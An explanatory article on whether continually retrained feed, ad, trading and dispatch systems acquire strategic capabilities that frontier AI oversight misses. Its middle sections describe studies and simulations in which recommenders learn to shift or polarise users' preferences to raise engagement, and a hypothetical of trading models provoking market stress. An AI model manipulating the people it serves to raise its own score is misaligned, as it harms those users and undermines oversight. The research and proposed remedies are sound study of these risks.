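# Do continually retrained recommendation, advertising, trading and logistics systems gain strategic capabilities that frontier AI rules miss?

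## What are continually retrained systems, and when is a capability strategic?

Companies now let machine-learning models make many routine decisions, such as which post appears at the top of a feed, which advertisement fills a slot on a page, what price to offer for a share, and which driver picks up which passenger. They usually keep updating these models on new data, sometimes for years, at intervals ranging from a few minutes to a few months. This practice is called continual retraining. A production system is one in live commercial use, as opposed to a research prototype.

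Much of the new data records how people reacted to the system's earlier actions. For example, a ranking model that learns from people's clicks is learning from their responses to posts the model itself showed them. Some researchers therefore worry that years of updates could produce a system that influences people, rivals or markets to raise its own score, even though nobody designed it to. Finding out whether that has happened requires separating ideas that are easily confused, such as predicting and planning.

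### Four systems in commercial use

A feed ranker produces the "For You" feed on the social network X. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the code that X released in 2025 and found that each time a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, scores them, filters out stale and unsafe ones, and mixes the rest with advertisements. According to the notes to a later release (X, 2026), a transformer (the neural-network design behind large language models) uses the user's history to estimate the probability that they will like, reply to, repost or report each post, among other actions. A formula then multiplies each probability by a weight, which is positive for likes and negative for reports, and adds up the results.

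Google's search-advertising model has a narrower task: it estimates the chance that someone will click a given ad after typing a given query. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which has billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For the query "yarn for sale", it might estimate a 15.3% chance of a click for one shop's ad and 10.4% for another's. An auction then combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids. If both shops bid the same amount per click, showing the first ad is worth about 50% more than showing the second, so the probabilities themselves must be accurate, as well as their order.

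The typical trading model predicts a price. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), many trading strategies start from such a prediction and add layers for risk and timing. Trading firms and hedge funds that use neural networks mostly run them inside fixed rules with a human in the loop. In April 2025, the Bank saw no sign that autonomous trading models were widely used.

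Finally, Lyft's dispatch system pairs waiting riders with free drivers every few seconds, choosing the set of pairings with the highest total value. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, report that since late 2021 this value has included an estimate of what the driver will earn after the ride.

Each system has a model, an objective and training data. The objective is the quantity training raises or the error it lowers, and it can differ from what the company wants. Google wants revenue, but it trains its click model to estimate clicks accurately.

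The feedback loop is the cycle in which a system's outputs change its next training data. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes an unusually simple example, a system named LEAP that chooses hardware for computing jobs. Every job that LEAP places adds a speed measurement to a table. Each night a new model trains on the last 30 days of that table, about 750,000 job attempts, and then places the next jobs. Hardware that LEAP avoids will tend to produce fewer measurements, which leaves less chance to correct a bad estimate. In a social media feed, the loop depends on how people respond, which makes it much harder to follow. When Twitter (now X) published its code in 2023, readers could see that it boosted paying subscribers, but not how much the boost increased their reach. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* estimated the gain at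 anything from less than double to more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet.

### How often companies retrain

Periodic retraining builds a new model from a recent window of data and replaces the old one, as LEAP does nightly. Incremental retraining continues from the existing parameters. Netflix uses both methods for the model in *GenPage* (2026), which composes the homepage. Each day, training resumes from the previous day's version on the latest day's data, plus a sample of older data to stop the model from forgetting. At longer intervals, engineers run a large training pass over a broad span of history. In *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025), Snap updates existing models weekly with the results of recently completed experiments. Online retraining updates the model on each batch of events as it arrives, with no separate training period.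 Google's click model is trained this way, passing once through the log in time order and continuing as new queries come in.

The best-documented online system is probably ByteDance's. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system matches user actions, such as clicks and likes, with data about what the user saw. Each match becomes a training example within moments. Training machines learn from these examples and send updated parameters to the machines that serve recommendations. A production model can fill several terabytes, so they send only part of it at a time. About every minute, they send the parameters for particular users or items that have changed. They send the parameters shared by all users, which change more slowly, once a day.

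Liu and colleagues tested the effect of update frequency on a public set of ad clicks, comparing updates every five hours, every hour and every half hour. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The three schedules reached 79.66%, 79.78% and 79.80%, against about 79.4% for a model without online updates. These differences are small, but in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days.

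A company may update one system on several schedules. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes three tiers: small local adjustments within the hour, a full synchronisation every hour, and complete retraining over days or weeks when something basic changes, such as the architecture. *When to Retrain* (2026) cites slower industrial pipelines that need hours to days to deploy a new model, and finds that under such delays a fixed schedule works better than retraining in response to an alarm.

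Operators usually retrain these systems because tastes, prices and catalogues change, which makes an old model perform worse. Much retraining therefore only maintains performance. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), a version six months out of date lost 3.40 points of its gain.

### Prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

Supervised learning fits a model to past examples with known answers. The click model takes an ad and a query and outputs the probability of a click. Training adjusts the model's parameters according to whether the user clicked, without accounting for anything that happens afterwards.

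A bandit algorithm chooses an action and learns only how well that action worked, so it has to explore by sometimes choosing options it has little data on. *Online Matching* (2023) presents a bandit algorithm for large-scale recommendations. A standard bandit does not plan, because it treats each choice separately.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward in which a system learns which actions raise its total reward, including reward that comes later. Lyft's version shows the mechanics. The state *s* is a driver's place and time, the action is to take a request or stay idle, and the reward *r* is the fare. The system keeps an estimate *V(s)* of what a driver in that state will earn over the coming hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate is $225. In its simplest form, each ride corrects the estimate as follows:

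V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ^d · V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here *s′* is the state in which the ride ends, *d* is the ride's duration, α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later earnings. The term in brackets measures how much better the ride is than the average from that place and hour.

In an example with invented figures, the Oakland driver could take a $45 ride to San Francisco and expect to earn another $200 there, or a $60 ride to a suburb and expect another $140. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, the first ride is worth 45 + 200 − 225 = +$20 and the second 60 + 140 − 225 = −$25. Lyft's method therefore favours the San Francisco ride, while a dispatcher that looked only at fares would choose the suburban one.

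The discount factor, γ, largely determines the horizon, which is how far into the future the rewards counted in training extend. With γ at 0, only the present fare counts. At 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one, and at 0.99 about 90%. The horizon determines which side effects can increase the system's reward. Making a user more habit-bound next month increases it if training counts next month's visits, but not if training counts only the next click. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) cites several earlier papers for the claim that long-horizon recommenders have an incentive to change users' preferences and beliefs, and adds that measuring this in real products remains an open problem.

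Using reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a system plan far ahead, however. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that serves over 400 million users and uses reinforcement learning in its continual updates. Its reward is the business value of a ranked list of ads. Planning over a user's next month would need a different reward.

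### Capability creep

Capability creep is a gradual gain in what a system can do, through many updates, none of which anyone reviews as a new system. The conditions for it are ordinary. For example, when LEAP's nightly run finishes, it redirects a pointer to the new model, which goes live without any change to the code. The run checks the model's accuracy on the most recent day's data, but this would not show whether the model had acquired a new kind of behaviour. People affected by the system may notice only that something is different. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title phrase for cases where users cannot understand why the same input now gives a different output.

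Function creep occurs when people find new uses for an unchanged system. The AI Now Institute gives the example of an employer who starts tracking attendance with a system meant to control access to company grounds. Data drift occurs when the world changes but the model does not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction model trained in summer and then used in snow. Auto-induced distributional shift is the special case in which the system's own actions cause the change.

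The staleness figures suggest that much retraining only restores performance lost over time, rather than adding capability. But Chan and colleagues argue that agency can emerge from general improvements even when designers do not build it in. Their examples come mostly from language models, which picked up arithmetic and step-by-step reasoning as they grew. The same could conceivably happen in a feed ranker, but these examples do not show that it does.

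### Three tests for a strategic capability

A strategic capability is the ability to choose actions for their effect on how people, rivals or markets will behave later, including at a short-term cost. Three tests help to identify it:

- Reaction: do the system's choices take account of how others will respond to them?
- Sacrifice: does it give up reward now for more reward later?
- Influence: does it change its environment in ways that raise its score?

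A system should have to pass all of these tests, because any one alone is too easy. A thermostat, for example, passes the influence test because it switches on the heating and moves the room towards the set temperature. But it has no rival whose responses it must anticipate, and a simple thermostat never lets the room get colder now to make it warmer later.

A click predictor fails the reaction and sacrifice tests because training only compares each estimate with one outcome. Whether it passes the influence test is less clear. The predictor's estimates help decide which ads people see, which changes later data, but the objective doesn't reward changing that data in a helpful direction. Training therefore doesn't appear to favor estimates for their effects on later data.

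A chess engine passes all three tests. It works through the opponent's replies, gives up a queen to force mate, and steers the game towards positions that it can win. It is also harmless, because it can act only on the board. A system can therefore be strategic without being general or dangerous, so an assessment of a commercial system should ask whose reactions its training covers.

Chan and colleagues list four related characteristics of agency, which they treat as matters of degree. Underspecification is the extent to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the extent to which it acts without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the extent to which it behaves as if built for a measurable objective. Long-term planning is the extent to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time or plans far ahead.

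Long-term planning overlaps with the sacrifice test, and the influence test presupposes a goal. The two schemes differ in that only the tests require other people to react to the system. Chan and colleagues mention Google's use of reinforcement learning to control data-centre cooling. Such a controller could score well on all four marks but would fail the reaction test, because pumps and chillers do not adapt to its policy as a competitor would. A pricing model whose every suggestion goes to a manager for approval has little direct impact, but it could still have learned how rivals respond to a price cut. Directness is therefore a better guide to how quickly harm could follow than to whether a strategy exists. Underspecification matters because it leaves room for a learned strategy, meaning strategic behaviour that training produced and no person specified.

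### Four causes of a change in behaviour

When a production system starts to behave differently, a learned strategy is only one possible explanation, and usually not the first to consider.

New data alone may change a system's estimates. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand had risen and drivers were scarce, Lyft's estimates of drivers' future earnings climbed well above the previous week's and then fell back, though the learning method had not changed.

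A larger model with more training may also simply predict better what will hold someone's attention, which can look like cunning from outside. Training is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Under continual retraining these add up across runs, so a nightly run of 10^18 FLOP comes to 3.65 × 10^20 over a year.

Frontier AI oversight consists of the laws, company frameworks and evaluations aimed at the most capable general-purpose models. It often focuses on individual models and, according to a critique by Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), rests on the assumption that capability depends mainly on training compute and data. Some of its legal rules apply only above a stated amount of training compute, measured in FLOP.

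People may also have changed the objective. Bekavac and Mayer note that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like in the ranking formula Twitter disclosed in 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the figure for a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. If the weight on a like stayed the same, a reply is now worth 10 likes. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while another has a 2% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply. If a like counts as 1, the second post scores higher under the old ratio, by 0.425 to 0.37. The new ratio puts the first post ahead, by 0.20 to 0.17, so the feed changes visibly without the model learning anything.

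The remaining cause is a learned strategy. The Bank of England describes a possible future, under more autonomous trading, in which trading models learn that market stress raises their profits and then act to make stress more likely. It does not present this as something it has observed. To establish such a case, an investigator would have to rule out the other three causes and then show that the behaviour passes the tests.

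Outsiders can seldom rule out a staff edit as the cause of a change in a system's behavior. X released its 2025 update as a single change that added 65,319 lines of code, and Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release omits. X did publish its new ranking weights in August 2026. If it had kept them private, a user who noticed fewer argumentative threads that month would have had little way to tell whether X's staff had made an edit or the ranker had learned the change.

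## How can retraining reward a system for influencing what it predicts?

A system can come to influence people even when its trainers care only about the next click. In an example with invented numbers, a news app shows each user one article today and one tomorrow. Users click article A with probability 0.5 every time. They click article B with probability 0.4 the first time they see it, but seeing it once raises that probability to 0.7 the next time.

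A short-sighted learner shows A because it yields 0.5 expected clicks per user today, against 0.4 for B. Its users still won't have seen B tomorrow, so it will make the same choice again, for a two-day total of 1.0. Showing B on both days would yield 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. A learner that planned over both days would choose B if its discount factor γ were above 0.5, since 0.4 + 0.7γ then exceeds 0.5 + 0.5γ.

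Now suppose the company runs two variants of the short-sighted learner on separate groups of users, and one variant happens to overrate B. After two days, the company keeps the variant that got more clicks, which is the one that shows B. If clicks are independent, about 750 users per group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody trained either variant to plan, but the one the company keeps loses some clicks on the first day and gains more on the second by changing what its users will click.

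The main studies of this effect are mathematical or use simulated users. None of them shows it in a production system.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender that is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. The second method relies on auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system's outputs change the data it later receives. Such shifts can be desirable. For example, an effective collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who hear it crash less often. Shifts become a problem when a learner improves its score through one that its designers didn't intend it to use.

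The paper distinguishes three things that people often confuse. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner, given unlimited capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the news app, the incentive to show B is always present. Short-sighted training hides it and the two-day comparison reveals it, even though the company counts clicks in both cases.

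Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. If the penalty is squared error, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now and lowers the next step's by the other number's whole variance.

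The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Constant defection therefore earns −0.5 per round, and constant cooperation earns 0. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should maximize only its current reward by defecting, and cooperating counts as failing.

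Learners given ordinary training almost always passed the tests. The next experiments added an outer loop, a process that compares the results of training and uses them to steer it. This loop was population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, after every interval, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner's own training stayed short-sighted, but many populations now failed the tests. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain a far-sighted outlier, and with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying.

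As in the news app, far-sighted behaviour arises partly because the outer loop scores learners over a longer period than their own training does. In experiments with an outer loop that simply maximised total reward over the interval, this behaviour appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training produced it even at one step, probably because cooperation is correlated across rounds. A learner that cooperates now most likely cooperated in the last round too and is receiving the benefit, so cooperators have higher scores when the copying happens.

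That correlation can mislead even a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs with the discount factor at 0, but only when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and memory. Otherwise it always defected.

The paper's larger experiment simulates a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article always raises that user type's interest in the topic, and users who see articles that interest them return more often. A small neural network predicts what each user will click. The researchers ran 20 such networks at a time, with and without copying the most accurate ones every ten steps. Copying made accuracy rise faster and made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The mix of user types also changed faster, usually collapsing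 to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Drift was built into the simulation, so the relevant finding is that the outer loop increased it. This increase appeared only when user types started out about equally common, loyalty changed faster than interests, and accuracy was above 60%. Below that accuracy, populations with copying caused less drift than those without. If real feeds had a similar threshold, routine updates could raise a system's accuracy past it with no change in how the company trains it. That would be a clear case of capability creep, but one toy simulation is weak evidence for expecting it.

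Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner changes its users, the next learner gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour to near its baseline level, although small populations with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to drift when combined with copying. The researchers think it suits that setting badly because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

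### What retraining settles on

A branch of learning theory addresses the separate question of whether retraining alone rewards influence. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise once that model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it produces itself:

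PR(θ) = E[ loss(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining doesn't minimise this quantity. It takes the data that the last model produced as given, and finds the best model for them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ loss(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

If this process settles, it reaches a *performatively stable* model, which is already the best fit to the data it generates. This model can differ from the *performatively optimal* one, which has the lowest performative risk.

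Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin. A feature *x* is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. With μ and ε both at 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 moves θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and it converges on 0.25. When *x* is +1, that stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches the coin's true probability.

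The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. It predicts an 83% chance of heads when the true chance is 77%. This exaggeration makes the coin less random, so the model's average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188.

Retraining alone doesn't reach that model, but choosing among live variants could. Each variant is scored on users who have already reacted to it, so its score estimates its performative risk. A company that kept choosing the variant with the lowest live error would move from 0.25 towards 0.33. The theory therefore supports Krueger and colleagues' finding, from simulations, that the inner loop mostly ignores influence while the outer loop can reward it.

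How much a system can gain by influencing outcomes depends on how strongly its predictions affect them. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and small changes to the model change the data only slightly. Under these conditions, stable and optimal models are close together.

Large platforms may have more influence than that. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a model that predicts how long people will watch a video, on a platform that gives videos with high predictions more prominence. Watch time then equals α times the video's quality plus β times the prediction. If training includes a penalty δ on large predictions, each round gives

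new prediction = (α · quality + β · old prediction) / (1 + δ)

With α = 1, β = 1.5 and no penalty, predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 1, they settle at exactly twice each video's quality, which ranks the videos correctly even though the platform's influence outweighs quality. So feedback does not always make predictions grow without limit.

A worse video can rank higher if some videos respond to promotion more than others. In Hardt's formula for this case, the prediction settles at quality/(1 + δ − β), where δ is the penalty and β is how strongly each video responds to promotion. Without a penalty, a video of quality 1.2 and β = 0.4 settles at 2.0, while one of quality 1.0 and β = 0.6 settles at 2.5. The retraining loop favours the videos that are easiest to promote, without any strategy by the system.

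Other recent work examines what a company can learn inside such a loop. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) guarantees a form of stability for online learners however people respond, but notes that a single stable model may not exist when predictions strongly influence people. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a worst case in which an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population defies them, so the company would mistake its influence on those users for accuracy.

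### Does the incentive reach short-sighted systems?

According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly train recommenders to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, and then display the items with the highest predictions. This is a serious objection to the argument above, because such training does not reward a recommender for future clicks. Ordinary training also almost always passed the unit tests.

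The objection holds for the click predictor alone. But companies also choose which predictor to deploy, usually by comparing variants on live users, and some have begun to automate that choice. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes software at YouTube in which language-model agents propose changes to the system that ranks videos on the watch page. A fast loop screens the proposals offline, and a slow loop tests the remaining ones on live users against the company's main business metrics. On average, the resulting improvements beat 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on a YouTube-wide metric. *AgentX* (2026) describes a similar closed loop, with guardrails that can block a change. *RecHarness* (2026) notes that the business metrics in YouTube's slow loop are delayed. Gains from influencing users would show up in delayed metrics.

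These systems have the same two-loop structure as the simulations, but with differences that probably weaken the effect. Population-based training copies a learner's parameters, and with them any behaviour that happened to raise its reward. A live test more often selects a design, such as a new architecture or loss function, and the model then continues to learn from new data. A live test also rewards only what happens before it ends, so a two-week test can't favour behaviour that takes three months to produce a benefit. The papers report business gains but don't show that any came from changing users.

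Larger platforms can detect smaller effects. In the news app, detecting a gain of 0.001 clicks per user instead of 0.1 would take about 7.5 million users per group. That is far beyond a laboratory study but feasible for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The effects of a test can also outlast it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) uses a field experiment with videos reminding people to sleep to explain how responses to a temporary boost can enter the training data and shape later recommendations.

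Long-horizon metrics are a more direct way to reward influence. *Impatient Bandits* describes a method for Spotify that adds a "stickiness" model to an existing model of brief engagement. The stickiness model forecasts how strong a listening habit a user will form with an item. Ranking by such a forecast can favour B on the first day, without an outer loop or step-by-step planning. Because people chose habit formation as the goal, pursuing it is not a learned strategy, though the methods the system finds for forming habits could be.

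### Recommenders that plan

If training explicitly counts later rewards, the incentive is no longer hidden. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its suggestions to raise long-term engagement. By their test, a system exploits tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences.

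Researchers trained a Q-learning system on five simulated users, from "strong left" to "strong right". In each session it made 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strong-left user initially clicked left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. Based on studies of polarisation on social media, the researchers assumed that showing users articles from the opposing side would gradually make them more likely to click articles from their own side.

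With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their views. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists didn't polarise in this simulation, and the system showed them what they liked. The same pattern appeared with users who hadn't appeared in training.

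This behaviour passes all three tests for a strategic capability, since the system anticipates a reaction, sacrifices clicks and changes its users to its own benefit. But the researchers had built the means of influence into a simulated world with three sources and very little else to learn. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the best source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept converging on the manipulative policy although a harmless one did about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that manipulation gained little here. Their form of Q-learning provably converges on the best policy even if its advantage is tiny, while a noisy production system might never find it.

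Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared recommenders that plan ahead with short-sighted ones. Their simulated users' preferences move towards whatever promises more engagement. In two regions of the preference space, users choose less randomly, so a recommender gets more reward by steering them there. The researchers scored each recommender by the value of what users chose, judged by the users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

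| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender did best when judged by the preferences it had helped create and worst by the other two standards. The short-sighted recommender also pushed users in that direction, though less strongly, so removing the incentive to influence people doesn't remove the influence.

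The penalty in the last row rewards the recommender for choices that users would also have valued without its influence. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%. They also trained a model on logged behaviour to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift users' preferences. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive to influence users, and that real users may behave differently.

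### Russell's claim about predictable users

The best-known version of this worry comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that content-selection algorithms "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour". In a bolder passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

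It begins with systems that maximise clicks or something similar. That is roughly right for many feeds, though not for Google's click model.

Russell's argument also depends on training that rewards later clicks, though he mentions this long-term objective only briefly. A recommender that plans ahead has such an objective, and a short-sighted one may acquire something like it through selection among variants.

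Recommendations must also be able to change what people want. Some influence is plausible, since Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a false story once makes it seem more accurate. But believing a headline is very different from acquiring a new taste, and people can resist influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who gradually use a platform less, after which their opinions drift back to where they began. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their preferences. Both papers also rely on models, but they show how much the result depends on assuming that users are passive.

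The premise that extreme users are more predictable has the least support in this research. The simulations can't establish it, because they assume from the start which users are easy to please. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the centrist starts out clicking centrist articles with probability 0.4, the same as strong partisans clicking articles from their own side. Someone who watches only chess videos is also very predictable, so a system that made users more predictable might narrow their tastes without making them politically extreme.

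Finally, the system has to discover that changing people improves its results. According to the forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would discover this, but current systems probably don't. Any gain from changing people is likely to be lost in the noise, next to the much larger gain from showing them what they already like. The 60% threshold in the news simulation is consistent with this view, since weak learners there had better ways to improve. The argument is less convincing for a company that compares variants on millions of users, because a test that size can detect very small gains.

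Russell's mechanism is therefore coherent, and simulated systems that plan ahead learn versions of it. But the evidence he gives doesn't justify his confidence that feeds work this way. The political consequences would need separate proof, and he is more careful about them in the essay, writing only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes keeping the metric but changing which effects count towards it. The paper calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and deliberate action could easily harm it. Political beliefs are an example. Nobody wants to specify which ones a recommender should promote, so the aim is to give it no reason to promote any.

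The method begins with a causal diagram of how an action can affect the reward. A recommendation may earn clicks directly, because the user likes the article, or indirectly, by changing what the user likes. The designer removes the indirect path by calculating the reward as if the user's preferences had developed as they would under some default behaviour. In the news app, this means scoring the second showing of B at 0.4 instead of 0.7. Showing B twice is then worth 0.8, less than the 1.0 from showing A twice, so the system no longer has an incentive to change the user's preferences.

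The system can still respond to changes that it didn't seek. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts while a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1, but it uses the short path if the person ends up in the river by accident.

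Farquhar and colleagues also reran Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests as delicate but letting the system try to influence their loyalty. They applied the corrected score in the outer loop, where the networks compete. Interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping slowed drift at first but led to more of it in the end. Interests drifted somewhat even under random recommendations, because users in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see. The corrected score makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are harmless, and Farquhar and colleagues see no easy way to prove that they are.

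Applying the method to a real feed would be much harder. The company would have to measure preferences, which it can't observe directly, and estimate how they would have developed otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method needs, so the estimates require further assumptions. The company would also have to correct the metric it uses to choose between variants, since correcting only the click model would leave the outer loop unchanged.

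The simplest fix is to freeze a model of each user's preferences and score recommendations against it. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that this would fail a user who independently develops an interest in politics, because the system would keep making recommendations based on their old preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests capping how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both at each step and in total, compared with a baseline policy. The cap would also limit the unintended drift that path-specific objectives do not prevent. However, someone still has to choose the baseline, and the paper acknowledges that the right choice depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

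## How have recommendation and advertising models grown in scale and planning?

Recommendation and advertising models have become much better at predicting what people will do, and have grown to a size that only language models once reached. Planning ahead is a separate ability that has changed much less. A company can make a model a thousand times larger while still training it to predict a single click, or train a small model to earn rewards over several days. In published systems, the largest models are usually not the ones that plan furthest ahead.

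### From embedding tables to sequence models

For about a decade, most large recommenders were click predictors built around embedding tables, which store a list of learned numbers for each user, post or ad. A fairly small neural network combines the relevant lists with hand-designed features, such as how often a user clicks on posts about football. The tables hold nearly all of the parameters. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the neural network held only 0.4% of the parameters in one of YouTube's best models of this kind. Such models are good at memorising who clicked on what, but extra computing power soon stops improving them.

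Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, got past that limit at Meta by treating a user's history much as a language model treats a sentence. The history becomes a sequence that alternates between posts and the user's responses to them. To rank a new post, the model adds it to the end of the sequence and predicts the response. The model's design, HSTU, is a modified transformer. One of the changes helps it track how strong a user's interests are as well as what they are.

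The older models stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters. The new ones reached 1.5 trillion and kept improving as training compute rose by a factor of up to 1,000. *Scaling Law of Large Sequential Recommendation Models* (2023) had already found a similar pattern, but only in models of up to 0.8 billion parameters. For the stage that picks out candidate posts, Zhai and colleagues fitted this curve:

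hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 · ln(C)

Here *C* is training compute per day, in units of 10^15 FLOP, and the hit rate is how often the right item appears among the model's top 100 candidates. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 4.5 percentage points to the hit rate. Each additional point therefore takes more compute than the last, but a company can estimate the gain before buying the chips.

In a live test of ranking, the new design raised Meta's main engagement measure by 12.4% and its main consumption measure by 4.4%. Because Meta trains these models continuously, Zhai and colleagues counted a year of training compute for each one. The largest model used nearly as much as the language models GPT-3 and Llama 2.

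All of these gains are in prediction. The model still estimates how a user will respond to a post, and its training does not reward it for what the user does a week later.

### How Meta's advertising model works

Meta launched its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) in 2025. Meta says the model predicts clicks and conversions, which are purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants. It does not write ads, despite its name.

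According to Meta, GEM takes two kinds of input. One is a sequence of up to thousands of things a person has viewed, clicked or otherwise interacted with, including ordinary posts and ads. The other is information that doesn't form a sequence, such as the person's age and location and the ad's format. Separate parts of the network process each kind, and further layers then alternate between processing the sequence and combining it with the other input. Earlier designs compressed the sequence into a short summary first, which lost detail. GEM also learns across apps, so a person's response to video ads on Instagram can improve predictions for the Facebook feed.

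GEM has trillions of sparse parameters and billions of dense ones. The sparse parameters sit in embedding tables, and each prediction uses only the rows for the user, ad and other features involved. The dense parameters make up the neural network, which does most of the arithmetic. The total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much computing GEM does.

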